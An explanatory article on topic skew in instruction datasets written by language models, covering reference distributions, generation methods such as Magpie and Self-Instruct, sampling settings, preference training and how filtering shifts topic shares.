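# Topic skew in instruction datasets generated by language models

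## Synthetic instruction datasets and the meaning of topic skew

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests, each with an answer, that developers use to train a language model to respond usefully to people. Many developers now have another language model write the requests. The resulting datasets can concentrate on a few subjects without anyone having chosen the mix. The share of mathematics, for example, ranges from a great deal to hardly any. Topic skew is this imbalance measured against a stated standard, and its size and sometimes its direction depend on which standard is used.

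### Instruction tuning

Chatbots are usually trained in two stages, as Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) explain in *How People Use ChatGPT*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word over an enormous body of text. In post-training, it learns to produce good responses to what people type. Post-training often includes instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on instructions paired with responses.

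Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMath*, give a simple pair. The instruction states that James buys five packs of beef, each weighing four pounds, at $5.50 a pound, and asks how much he paid. The response works out that he bought 20 pounds and paid $110. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters so that this response becomes more probable after that instruction. For a dataset of n pairs, with instructions I and responses R, training raises the sum

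Σₖ log p(Rₖ | Iₖ), for k = 1, …, n,

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the response. In this form of training the model practises answering rather than asking, and the instructions settle what it practises on. A topic that supplies 30% of the pairs supplies 30% of the terms in the sum, although long responses contribute more words, and so more training signal, than short ones.

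A base model has had only pre-training, while an aligned model has been trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked one model of each kind for three examples of how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model, gave three variations on the phrase "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations, described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. The base LLaMA models did respectably on conventional tests of knowledge, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly changed how the model responded.

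### Synthetic instructions and records of real users

A synthetic dataset can involve three models. The generator writes the instructions, the responder writes the responses, and developers fine-tune the student on the resulting pairs. One model may be both generator and responder, as in Alpaca, an early synthetic dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions and responses for all 52,002 pairs. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) lists Alpaca alongside Dolly, a dataset of 15,011 pairs written entirely by people.

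Cost explains much of the difference. Good questions written by experts are expensive. GPQA, a science test of about 500 multiple-choice questions, cost more than $120,000 to produce, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used an eight-billion-parameter model to make about three million pairs, none written by a person, in 206 GPU hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). Their second motive was that companies such as Meta publish the weights of their aligned models but keep the instruction data private, so outsiders who want comparable data have to make it.

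Licensing is another reason to use synthetic data. When Ma and colleagues built a dataset on existing conversations, they discarded the original responses, partly because some came from proprietary models, and had open-weight models write new ones so that they could release the whole set on permissive terms. In *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) also cite privacy and control over the mix of data, since a developer can generate more of whatever is scarce. But a developer who doesn't specify a mix gets whatever the generator and later processing produce.

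The main alternative is a log of what real users type. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran a free website offering 25 models from April to August 2023 and published a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses. They explain that such logs are rare because most groups cannot afford to host the models, and companies with plenty of user requests withhold them for competitive reasons. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published, and gathered slightly more than a million by May 2024.

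Logs also have faults. WildChat has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic in the later part, much of which is not conversation, and excludes all data from September 2024 onwards. Human-written instructions can still be better for training than synthetic ones. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of 200,000 instruction-response pairs, with the same model writing the responses in both. The model scored 6.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, when trained with instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 5.82 when trained with Magpie's synthetic instructions. In their main comparison, human-written instructions gave better results for three of the four models they fine-tuned. The two kinds of instruction differ in phrasing and difficulty as well as topic, so topic alone may not explain the gap.

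### Subject, task and intent

People use the word "topic" for at least three different things. Suppose a user pastes in a proof that the square root of two is irrational and asks whether it holds. The subject domain is mathematics. The task type is criticism of a supplied text, as it would be if the user asked for feedback on a cover letter. The intent is narrower than the task type, and here it is to check a proof. A request to summarise an article about prime numbers has the same subject domain but a different task type and intent.

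Published category lists often mix these senses. Zhao and colleagues ran an automatic classifier over the opening requests of English conversations in WildChat and reported 61.9% assistance with writing or creative writing, 13.6% analysis and explanation of decisions, 6.7% coding, 6.3% factual information and 6.1% mathematical reasoning. Writing is a task and mathematics is a subject, so an essay on the history of algebra could reasonably go under either. Chatterji and colleagues sorted about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025 into 24 categories. Mathematical calculation made up 3% and tutoring and teaching 10.2%. A pupil's question about fractions may well have been counted as tutoring, so the 3% probably underestimates the share of messages about mathematics. They also classified the messages by broad intent and found that 49% were requests for information or advice,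 40% were requests to get something done and 11% only expressed something. InsTag, a labelling tool, uses much finer intent tags and can attach several to one instruction.

Topic shares also depend on how finely the categories are divided, so they mean little without the list of categories. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues grouped 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by similarity of wording and concluded that most questions concerned coding and software. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) points out that some of these clusters overlap, such as one for help with the programming language Python and another for examples of Python code. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) divided 295,000 conversations from the same log into 150 clusters, merged these into four broad groups, and counted 132,000 conversations for knowledge questions,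 including mathematics problems, against 53,000 for coding. The two analyses also sampled differently (the first used follow-up messages, the second only opening ones), so the categories do not fully explain why coding ranked first in one and behind knowledge questions in the other.

### Skewed against what?

The topic share pᵢ is the fraction of a dataset's instructions that belong to topic i. A reference distribution, chosen as the standard of comparison, gives each topic a share qᵢ. The dataset has topic skew, relative to that reference, to the extent that the pᵢ differ from the qᵢ. Topic i is overrepresented if pᵢ is greater than qᵢ and underrepresented if it is smaller.

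We can compare an imaginary dataset of 1,000 instructions, 60 of them mathematics, with three references: equal shares for every category, the requests of WildChat's users, and GSM8K, a test that contains only arithmetic word problems.

| Category | Imaginary dataset | Equal shares | WildChat requests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 62.0% | 16.7% | 61.9% | 0% |
| Analysis and explanation | 13.5% | 16.7% | 13.6% | 0% |
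| Coding | 6.5% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Factual information | 6.5% | 16.7% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 6.0% | 16.7% | 6.1% | 100% |
| Everything else | 5.5% | 16.7% | 5.4% | 0% |

The dataset is badly skewed relative to an equal split across categories, since writing has nearly four times its equal share. It is balanced relative to WildChat's users, with every category within 0.2 percentage points of theirs. Its share of mathematics is 94 percentage points lower than GSM8K's.

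The equal share for each topic depends on how many categories someone chose, so it isn't a neutral standard. With six categories, the equal share is 16.7%, and the 60 mathematics instructions in this dataset fall below it. With the 24 categories of the ChatGPT study, it would be 4.2%, and the same 60 instructions would be above it.

Users' requests are a more natural standard for a general assistant, but there is no single population of users. Programming made up 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages, but 33% of work-related conversations with Claude in an earlier study that Chatterji and colleagues cite. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing chat logs, finds a cluster of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and one of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Some LMSYS-Chat-1M clusters contain so many copies of one template that Zheng and colleagues suspected scripts had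 submitted them, and they warned that their topic distribution might not reflect real-world use.

Reference distributions also go out of date. Technical help, which covers programming, calculation and data analysis, fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT use in the year to July 2025, perhaps because programmers had moved to other tools. The WildChat percentages are also imprecise because they come from a sample of only 1,000 conversations. Sampling alone gives the 6.1% for mathematics a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either side, so a dataset with 5% or 7% mathematics would be hard to distinguish from a balanced one.

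The choice of comparison data should depend on the student model's intended use. A developer has reason to use a user log for a public chatbot, or arithmetic problems for an arithmetic tutor.

### Mathematics on purpose

Some datasets contain only mathematics by design. One is MetaMathQA, the source of the problem about James and his beef. Yu and colleagues started from the roughly 15,000 training questions of GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo rephrase them and write additional solutions. They also reversed questions. In the reversed beef problem, the total of $110 is given and the task is to find the number of packs, x. They kept only solutions that reached the known correct answer. The finished dataset has 395,000 pairs, about 26 for every original question.

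By the definition above, MetaMathQA is extremely skewed relative to any general user log. But that skew is deliberate and clear from the dataset's name, so nobody would mistake it for a sample of what people ask chatbots. Unintended skew arises in datasets that were meant to be broad. Magpie, for instance, collects the instructions an aligned model writes when given no subject, and Xu and colleagues hold that these match what human users ask for in practice. This is a claim about a reference distribution, so it can be tested by measurement.

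### The tests and their own mix of subjects

Researchers judge a dataset largely by how well models trained on it do on a few standard tests, and these tests have topic shares too. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Mathematics therefore counts for an eighth of the score. GPT-4 grades each answer, typically from 1 to 10.

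AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes them as representative of what visitors typed into a public demonstration of the Alpaca model. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline model's answer, and the length-controlled score uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of the instructions are requests for information, while 6% are on coding and 3% on mathematics. That 3% is about 24 questions, so a student model could improve greatly at mathematics with little change in its score.

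Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. A language model compares each answer with a baseline. Li and colleagues drew two prompts from each of 250 topic clusters, but only after discarding clusters that scored low on qualities such as specificity and technical accuracy. Lin and colleagues found that more than 57% of the finished test is coding and debugging. Arena-Hard remains in use, and *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) includes it among eight tests for studying how language models behave as judges.

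One known weakness of such judges is grading mathematics. In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials, but in only three when it was given a worked solution.

GSM8K avoids the problem because a program can grade each answer by checking only the final number. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write its 8,500 problems, all of them grade-school mathematics, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. GPT-4 solved 92% of the test problems in 2023, so the test no longer separates strong models. It can still separate small student models, because LLaMA-2-7B, a base model of the kind researchers often fine-tune, solved 14.6%.

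## How an aligned model writes instructions and why they cluster

When a language model writes instructions, the subjects can come from its training, from material a developer shows it, or both. In Magpie they come almost entirely from training, because the developer names no subject. Older methods start from example instructions or a list of topics, which also affect the mix of subjects. Sampling settings and preference training can make a common subject even more common.

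### Magpie in two passes

A chat model receives a conversation as one long string of text, in which fixed markers separate the user's words from the assistant's. Xu and colleagues write the input for a single question as

x = T_pre ⊕ q ⊕ T_post

where q is the user's query and ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end. T_pre, the pre-query template, holds the markers that open the user's turn. T_post, the post-query template, closes that turn and opens the assistant's. In normal use a person types q, software adds the templates around it, and the model continues the string with a response.

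Magpie gives the model only T_pre. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and predicts again. After the markers that open a user's turn, the likely continuation is a user's message, such as "What materials should I use to build a nest?" Generation stops when the model produces an end marker, and the program saves the result as an instruction. Sending the same T_pre again usually gives a different instruction, because the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

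For the second pass, the program places the instruction between the two templates, as if a person had typed it, and the model responds. Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding, always taking the most probable token. For their three million pairs, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct took 1.55 hours on four graphics processors to write the instructions and 50 hours to write the responses. Using a different model for the responses would not change the topics, because the first pass has already determined them.

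### What the sampled topics estimate

The probability of a whole instruction is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given T_pre and the tokens before it:

p(q | T_pre) = Πₜ p(qₜ | T_pre, q₁, …, qₜ₋₁)

The model's own share for mathematics is the sum of this probability over every possible mathematics instruction. Nobody can list them all, but each run of the first pass draws one instruction from the distribution. The fraction of draws that are mathematics instructions therefore estimates the sum. With 10,000 draws and a true share of 5%, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. With three million draws it is less than 0.03 points, so chance cannot explain a noticeable skew in a dataset of that size.

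The draws, though, estimate the model's distribution over user messages, which need not match the messages people send. A company choosing fine-tuning data has aims other than copying a user log. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers commonly assemble small, targeted datasets to raise a model's scores on particular tests. If a company adds many mathematics problems for that purpose, its model may later write many when someone uses it to generate instructions.

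### The memorisation hypothesis

This explanation assumes that the model has learned what the instructions in its training data looked like. That is not obvious, because fine-tuning often trains the model on the responses alone, a practice called masking the loss on instructions. Xu and colleagues note that Magpie produces good instructions even from models trained this way. They hypothesise that models keep "an implicit memorization of instruction distributions", but leave the question to future research.

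Barbero and colleagues studied this in OLMo 2, a model whose developers have published its training data. They gave the 13-billion-parameter version the opening of its chat template and let it write both the question and the answer. For each output, they searched the 939,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning for the closest match. One output was a multiple-choice question on the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, with five options. A training example had the same calculation but different wrong answers. The two texts scored 0.70 for similarity when compared by characters, well below the usual 0.9 threshold for a copy, but 0.99 when compared by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

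The researchers found almost no copies when they used character matching on 100,000 outputs. They then compared embeddings for a million outputs, with a threshold of 0.95, and found a much higher rate. They estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation by at least a factor of ten, and conclude that models recite their alignment data, as Xu and colleagues had conjectured.

That is good evidence that individual examples survive in the model, but weaker evidence about topic shares. A type of problem that appears in thousands of near-identical versions is probably easier to memorise than a one-off request for advice, so formulaic subjects could make up more of the output than they did of the training data. The study also does not explain how models memorise instructions that developers mask. One possible explanation is that companies increasingly include alignment data in earlier stages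 of training, as the researchers also observe. If those stages use ordinary next-word prediction, the model practises predicting the instructions there.

### Generators differ in their subjects

If training determines what models write about, models with different training should write about different subjects. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, tested 16 models from four families. They wrote 36 openings that named no subject, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", and collected 16,000 continuations from each model. A language model then labelled the subject of each continuation.

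OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of texts and mathematics in 24.6%, together more than half of their output. The two subjects made up 22.7% of texts for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. Llama models wrote the least technical material, with literature their most common subject at 9.1%, followed by psychology and philosophy. Mathematics and programming still ranked among the top five categories for all the models. Kwon and Zou suggest that this may reflect the amount of both subjects in the training data, perhaps because popular tests reward skill in them.

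These figures describe free text rather than instructions. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template because, when they used it and put their openings inside the user's turn, the models tended to reply with a short question about what the user wanted. Magpie puts no text in the user's turn. The figures can't be read as Magpie topic shares, but they make it unlikely that every generator has the same skew. Xu and colleagues built their original datasets with Llama models and say that the proportion of reasoning instructions in them is small.

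The text a model is given to start from also affects what it writes. *Moir* (2026), a paper on editing what a model knows, shows 30 texts that OLMo-2-7B-Instruct wrote when given only a start-of-text marker, without the marker that opens a user's turn. They fall into a few narrow types, including worked mathematics and refusals, and several begin in the assistant's turn. A developer who left out the user marker would collect many answers and few questions.

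Giving models a free choice doesn't guarantee variety either. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models each wrote 20 pieces from a prompt that allowed any topic, format and style. The form varied from model to model, but the same abstract keywords kept recurring. Given the same prompt with a computer and web access, the more capable models often produced mathematical visualisations. These are again responses rather than instructions, but the models did choose their subjects.

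### Temperature and top-p

A program that samples from a model need not use the model's probabilities as they stand. The usual adjustment is temperature, T, which changes each option's probability pᵢ to

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. A lower one raises the leading option at the expense of the rest, and a higher one evens them out. With three options:

| Option | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.2 |
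|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The top-p cut-off keeps the most probable options until their total probability reaches p, and discards the others. If p were 0.75, it would keep A and B, which total 0.80, and drop C.

Both settings act on tokens and affect topics only indirectly, because a topic can be worded in many ways. Suppose that 40% of a model's instructions are mathematics and all of those begin with "Find", while the rest are split equally among six other opening words, at 10% each. "Find" is then the most likely first token, even though most instructions are not mathematics. At a temperature of 0.7, the share beginning with "Find" rises to 55%, and at 1.2 it falls to 35%. If the mathematics instructions had varied openings and the others all shared one, lowering the temperature would reduce the share of mathematics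 instead. A developer therefore cannot tell from the temperature alone which topics will gain.

Xu and colleagues tested temperatures of 1, 1.1 and 1.2 with top-p values of 1, 0.995 and 0.99. A language model rated the instructions for quality and difficulty, each from 1 to 5. As a measure of diversity, they took the average distance between an instruction's embedding and that of its nearest neighbour in the set. With top-p at 1, the results were:

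| Temperature | Quality | Difficulty | Distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.19 | 2.21 | 0.328 |
| 1.1 | 3.12 | 2.27 | 0.412 |
| 1.2 | 2.88 | 2.30 | 0.501 |

Top-p made less difference. At a temperature of 1.2, lowering top-p from 1 to 0.99 reduced the distance from 0.501 to 0.477 and raised quality slightly.

Higher temperatures produced instructions that were less alike but of somewhat lower quality. Part of the extra distance between instructions may come from stranger or less coherent text. Nearest-neighbour distance also does not measure topic shares, so a set consisting only of algebra problems could score well if no two were close to each other. The test therefore does not show whether temperature changed the proportion of mathematics.

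The released datasets also mix sampling settings. Of the three million pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only 300,000 were generated at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off, which samples from the model's unmodified distribution. The rest came from 11 other combinations, with temperatures up to 1.25. The dataset's topic shares are therefore an average over 12 somewhat different distributions.

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) describes a way to make the randomness in sampling affect meaning more. The model first samples a short statement of what it will write at a high temperature, then writes the text at a lower one. In an experiment on training with preference data, this produced better-rated responses than a single temperature did at the same level of diversity. The experiment measured diversity by overlap in wording, so it is only suggestive evidence about diversity of topics.

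### Methods that start from seeds

Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, begins with 175 human-written seed instructions. In each round, a program draws eight instructions from the growing pool, six human-written and two generated in earlier rounds, then shows them to the generator and asks for more. It adds a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

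Here the topic mix comes from the seeds and from whatever the generator tends to add. Repeated rounds can amplify a skew, because output from one round becomes input to the next. Suppose 10% of the seeds are mathematics, and the generator always returns 1.2 times the share of mathematics in its examples. If all the examples came from the previous round, mathematics would grow to 12%, 14.4% and 17.3% in three rounds, and keep growing. If six of the eight examples always came from the seeds, it would level off at about 12.9%. The fixed human examples limit the drift, but they also tie the dataset to the subjects of 175 instructions.

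The similarity filter removes instructions with repeated wording, but it can miss repeated subjects. "Find the area of a rectangle with length 5 and width 3" shares ten of its twelve words, in order, with the same problem for length 9 and width 4. Their similarity score is 0.83, so the filter rejects whichever comes later. A request to explain photosynthesis and one to describe how plants make food may share almost no words, so the filter would keep both. It could therefore limit formulaic math problems while letting instructions on a popular subject accumulate when their wording varies more.

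Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same generator, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They made 100,000 pairs with Self-Instruct and took 100,000 from Magpie. They concluded that the Self-Instruct instructions lacked diversity because the seed patterns largely constrained their format. On AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled measure, a student model trained on the Self-Instruct set scored 7.2% and one trained on the Magpie set scored 20.2%. The sets differed in much besides topic, so the gap does not isolate the effect of topic variety.

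Evol-Instruct, published in 2023 with the WizardLM models, rewrites existing instructions over several rounds. Most of its rewriting prompts are for making an instruction harder, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning steps. One is for writing a new instruction in the same domain but on a rarer topic. The mix of broad subjects therefore comes from the starting set, and both kinds of rewriting are meant to preserve it. Repeated rounds mainly make the instructions harder. They could still shift the topics a little if requiring more reasoning steps turns some everyday questions into calculations, or if rewriting fails more often for some subjects than for others.

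UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations also from 2023, starts from lists of anchor concepts. For one part of the dataset, a model divided 30 broad topics into more than a thousand subtopics and then wrote questions about each. Other parts start from common entities in the database Wikidata, types of writing, or existing texts. The mix of topics depends on what is on the lists and how many questions each entry receives. If 30 topics receive equal numbers of questions, each makes up 3.3% of the total, regardless of how often people ask about it. Generating more questions per entry enlarges the dataset without favouring any topic, so there is no feedback of the kind in Self-Instruct. But a subject missing from the lists will be rare, even if the generator would readily have written about it.

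Xu and colleagues compared datasets using a topic-diversity score that UltraChat's makers devised, in which a lower score means more varied topics. Alpaca, which uses a version of Self-Instruct, scored 0.13, UltraChat 0.10, Evol-Instruct 0.09, and their own two main datasets 0.05 and 0.06. The datasets used different generators as well as different methods, and a varied dataset can still be skewed relative to users' requests.

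### Does preference training narrow the output?

After instruction tuning, developers usually train a model on preferences. People or other models compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Many researchers have reported that models' responses become less varied afterwards, an effect they call mode collapse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of this effect to typicality bias, their term for human raters' tendency to prefer familiar text.

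They model the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the response really is, π_ref is its probability under the base model, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters reward a response for being typical as well as useful. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public preference dataset. The estimate was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, each with a margin of 0.07.

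Preference training normally includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Taking that to be the base model, the best attainable policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities, and it favors the more typical ones. This is the temperature formula again, with T equal to 1/γ, applied to whole responses. If α and β were equal, γ would be 2, and three equally useful responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would end up at 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105.

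How far this applies to instructions depends on whether the model writes them as its own response or as the user's turn. In Self-Instruct, the generator writes new instructions in response to a request, and the choice of subject is open enough that typicality could decide it. In Magpie, the model writes the instruction in the user's turn, but preference training scores only the assistant's turn. Training could still change what the model writes in the user's turn, because the same parameters produce both, but the formula doesn't predict how.

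The experiments in *Verbalized Sampling* concern responses. The method asks a model for several answers, with a probability for each, instead of one answer. On poems, stories and jokes, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a plain request. In the experiment closest to instruction data, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions for fine-tuning. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters averaged 27.2% on three mathematics tests before fine-tuning, 26.1% after training on questions from a plain request, and 32.7% after training on questions from the basic version of the method. Every question was mathematics, so the gain came from differences within one subject, and the experiment did not measure the balance between subjects.

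*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured repetition within and between models by sampling 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended queries. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. If instruction topics behaved the same way, combining several generators would broaden a dataset less than one might hope.

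Critics dispute how much of this is real convergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that randomly paired responses are a poor baseline, because answers to the same prompt share its subject and format. Even when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, their similarity exceeded 0.8 in 20% to 32% of pairs. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but without a set of human answers nobody can say whether people would repeat themselves less. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale. The critics do not deny concentration in the metaphor example, where 80.5% of the responses they collected from 15 newer models used the river metaphor. All of these findings concern answers to a fixed prompt,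 which supplies the subject.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even choice between options, tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts the leading option was ahead by more than 14 in log-probability, or odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about a thousand to one. The experiments did not involve instruction topics, but a developer who asks a model to "choose any subject" for each new question is relying on the same ability to choose at random.

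Fine-tuning can make a model's output more varied as well as less. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of models' output with that of a target set and finds that it can be too low or too high, depending on the model and the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning could move it towards the target in either case. However, the paper cites earlier findings that preference optimisation reduces diversity, and adds that this effect persists as the preference data grow.

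### Base models as generators

The most direct evidence on topics comes from Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*. They had the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B each write 500 posts in the style of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussions on 20 subjects. The model chose the newsgroup for each post. The base model covered 19 of the 20 groups, missing one on religion, while the tuned model covered 14. (A figure caption gives 60%, which would be 12.) The tuned model covered fewer groups even though it sampled at a higher temperature, 1.0 compared with 0.7.

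This result is limited because newsgroup posts aren't instructions, and covering a topic once is different from giving it a suitable share. The tuned version also had both instruction tuning and preference training, so the comparison cannot show which of them narrowed the choice of subjects. Still, the versions differed in subject as well as wording.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the two models on tasks where the prompt fixed the subject. Grade-school mathematics problems from the tuned model had an average similarity of 0.42, compared with 0.31 for the base model, and emails showed a similar gap. On a coding task, the base model had the higher similarity because it copied phrases from the examples in its prompt. The base model's texts were generally less convincing next to real ones, and one of its mathematics problems included an invented answer.

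In the Base-Refine (BARE) method, the base model drafts each item after seeing three examples, and the tuned model then corrects and clarifies the draft while keeping its idea. For mathematics, refinement barely changed the spread of similarities between items. A small Llama model solved 21.8% of a GSM8K sample before fine-tuning and 17.8% after training on 1,000 problems from the tuned model alone. After training on BARE data, it solved 29.8% in one set of results and 32.8% in another.

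To test whether the gain came only from having two steps, the researchers replaced the base model with the tuned one in the drafting step. Accuracy fell from 29.8% to 25.4%, and when GPT-4o did the refining, it fell from 35.8% to 30.8%. Refinement again made little difference to similarity, so any variety had to come from the first draft.

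## How filtering, answer checking and mixing change the topic shares

Before training, developers usually discard some of the generated instruction-response pairs, collect several responses to some instructions, and merge the result with other datasets. Each step can change the topic shares, even if nobody is thinking about topics.

### Survival rates

Suppose topic i has share pᵢ before filtering, and a fraction sᵢ of its instructions survive. Its share afterwards is

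pᵢ′ = pᵢsᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ

Suppose a hypothetical dataset has 1,000 instructions, 300 of them mathematics. If a filter keeps 80% of the mathematics instructions and 30% of the others, 240 mathematics instructions and 210 others remain. The share of mathematics rises from 30% to about 53%, even though the filter removed 60 mathematics instructions.

Scaling every topic's survival rate by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged. With survival rates of 40% and 15%, the dataset would be half the size, but mathematics would still make up 53%. The sum in the denominator is the average survival rate, so a topic's share grows when its survival rate is above average. Stricter filters can therefore skew the shares more. If a filter keeps half of a dataset, no topic can more than double its share, but if it keeps a tenth, a topic's share could grow tenfold.

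The rule also covers datasets with several responses per instruction, where sᵢ is the average number of pairs kept per instruction and can be more than one. If 100 of 1,000 prompts are mathematics and each yields 20 pairs, while the other 900 yield one each, mathematics is 10% of the prompts but 69% of the pairs.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on a family of open models, gives figures for a case in which filtering removed more of some datasets than others. The team ran public datasets through a general converter and then a program that checks mainly structure and format. In one set of 96,050 coding-agent examples, none passed. After an AI agent wrote a converter for that set, 86,842 did. A similar fix recovered 86,426 examples from a software-engineering set, where 58.8% had passed at first. Without the two fixes, the team's collection would have lost about a tenth of its code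 and software-engineering examples because of file layout.

### Magpie's filters

Xu and colleagues offer eight measures for filtering Magpie's output. Task category is one of them, but none of their ready-made filters uses it, including those for their two main filtered datasets, Air and Pro. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model generated the Air data, and the 70-billion-parameter one generated the Pro data.

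| Measure | Air | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of instruction | Good or better | Average or better |
| Rated difficulty | Medium or harder | No limit |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Reward | No limit | Above −12 |
| Reward minus base model's reward | Above 0 | No limit |
| Final selection | 300,000 longest responses | 300,000 longest responses |

A small Llama model rated quality and difficulty, and a separate model scored each response to produce the reward. Xu and colleagues compared the filters by how well the student model performed. They did not report topic shares before and after filtering, so the claims below about topics are inferences.

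The quality rating covers clarity, specificity and coherence. A self-contained algebra problem easily meets that standard, but a vague request for advice may not. The difficulty rating measures the knowledge a task requires, so a minimum of "medium" probably favours technical subjects over recipes and travel tips, though it would also remove simple arithmetic. Which instructions pass also depends on the model that rates them. A Qwen model gave the instructions in the Air set higher quality and difficulty ratings than the Llama model had.

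The reward threshold is meant to remove bad responses, such as repetition and refusals. If refusals are more common in medicine or law, those subjects' shares will shrink. A fixed threshold would also shrink the share of any subject that the reward model generally scores low. Subtracting the base model's reward for the same instruction avoids much of that problem, but filtering on the difference removes pairs where the base model's response already scored as high. The neighbour-distance setting probably matters least, because a minimum just above zero removes only near-duplicate instructions.

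Keeping the longest responses could have a large effect on topic shares. The Pro filter keeps 300,000 of a million conversations, or 30%, so a topic that kept 60% of its conversations would double its share. This step favours subjects with long answers, such as programming guides and stories. The solution to a short sum may take only a few lines, so mathematics could lose the share it gained from the quality rating. The effect might reverse if a reasoning model wrote the responses, because such models write out long working before they answer.

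In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) also selected by length when they built training data for reasoning models. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions to which a GPT model gave the longest responses. But they filtered each subject separately and then set the number of examples for each, so the filter could not change the balance between subjects.

Some developers apply different standards to different categories. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that the data for a set of Portuguese models included only examples scoring at least 4.5, except in general instruction following, where every example was kept. General instruction following ended up with 80.1% of the tokens and mathematics with 3.1%. The exemption can only have raised the general category's share, by an amount that depends on how many examples the threshold removed from the other categories.

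### Why mathematics and code are easy to mass-produce

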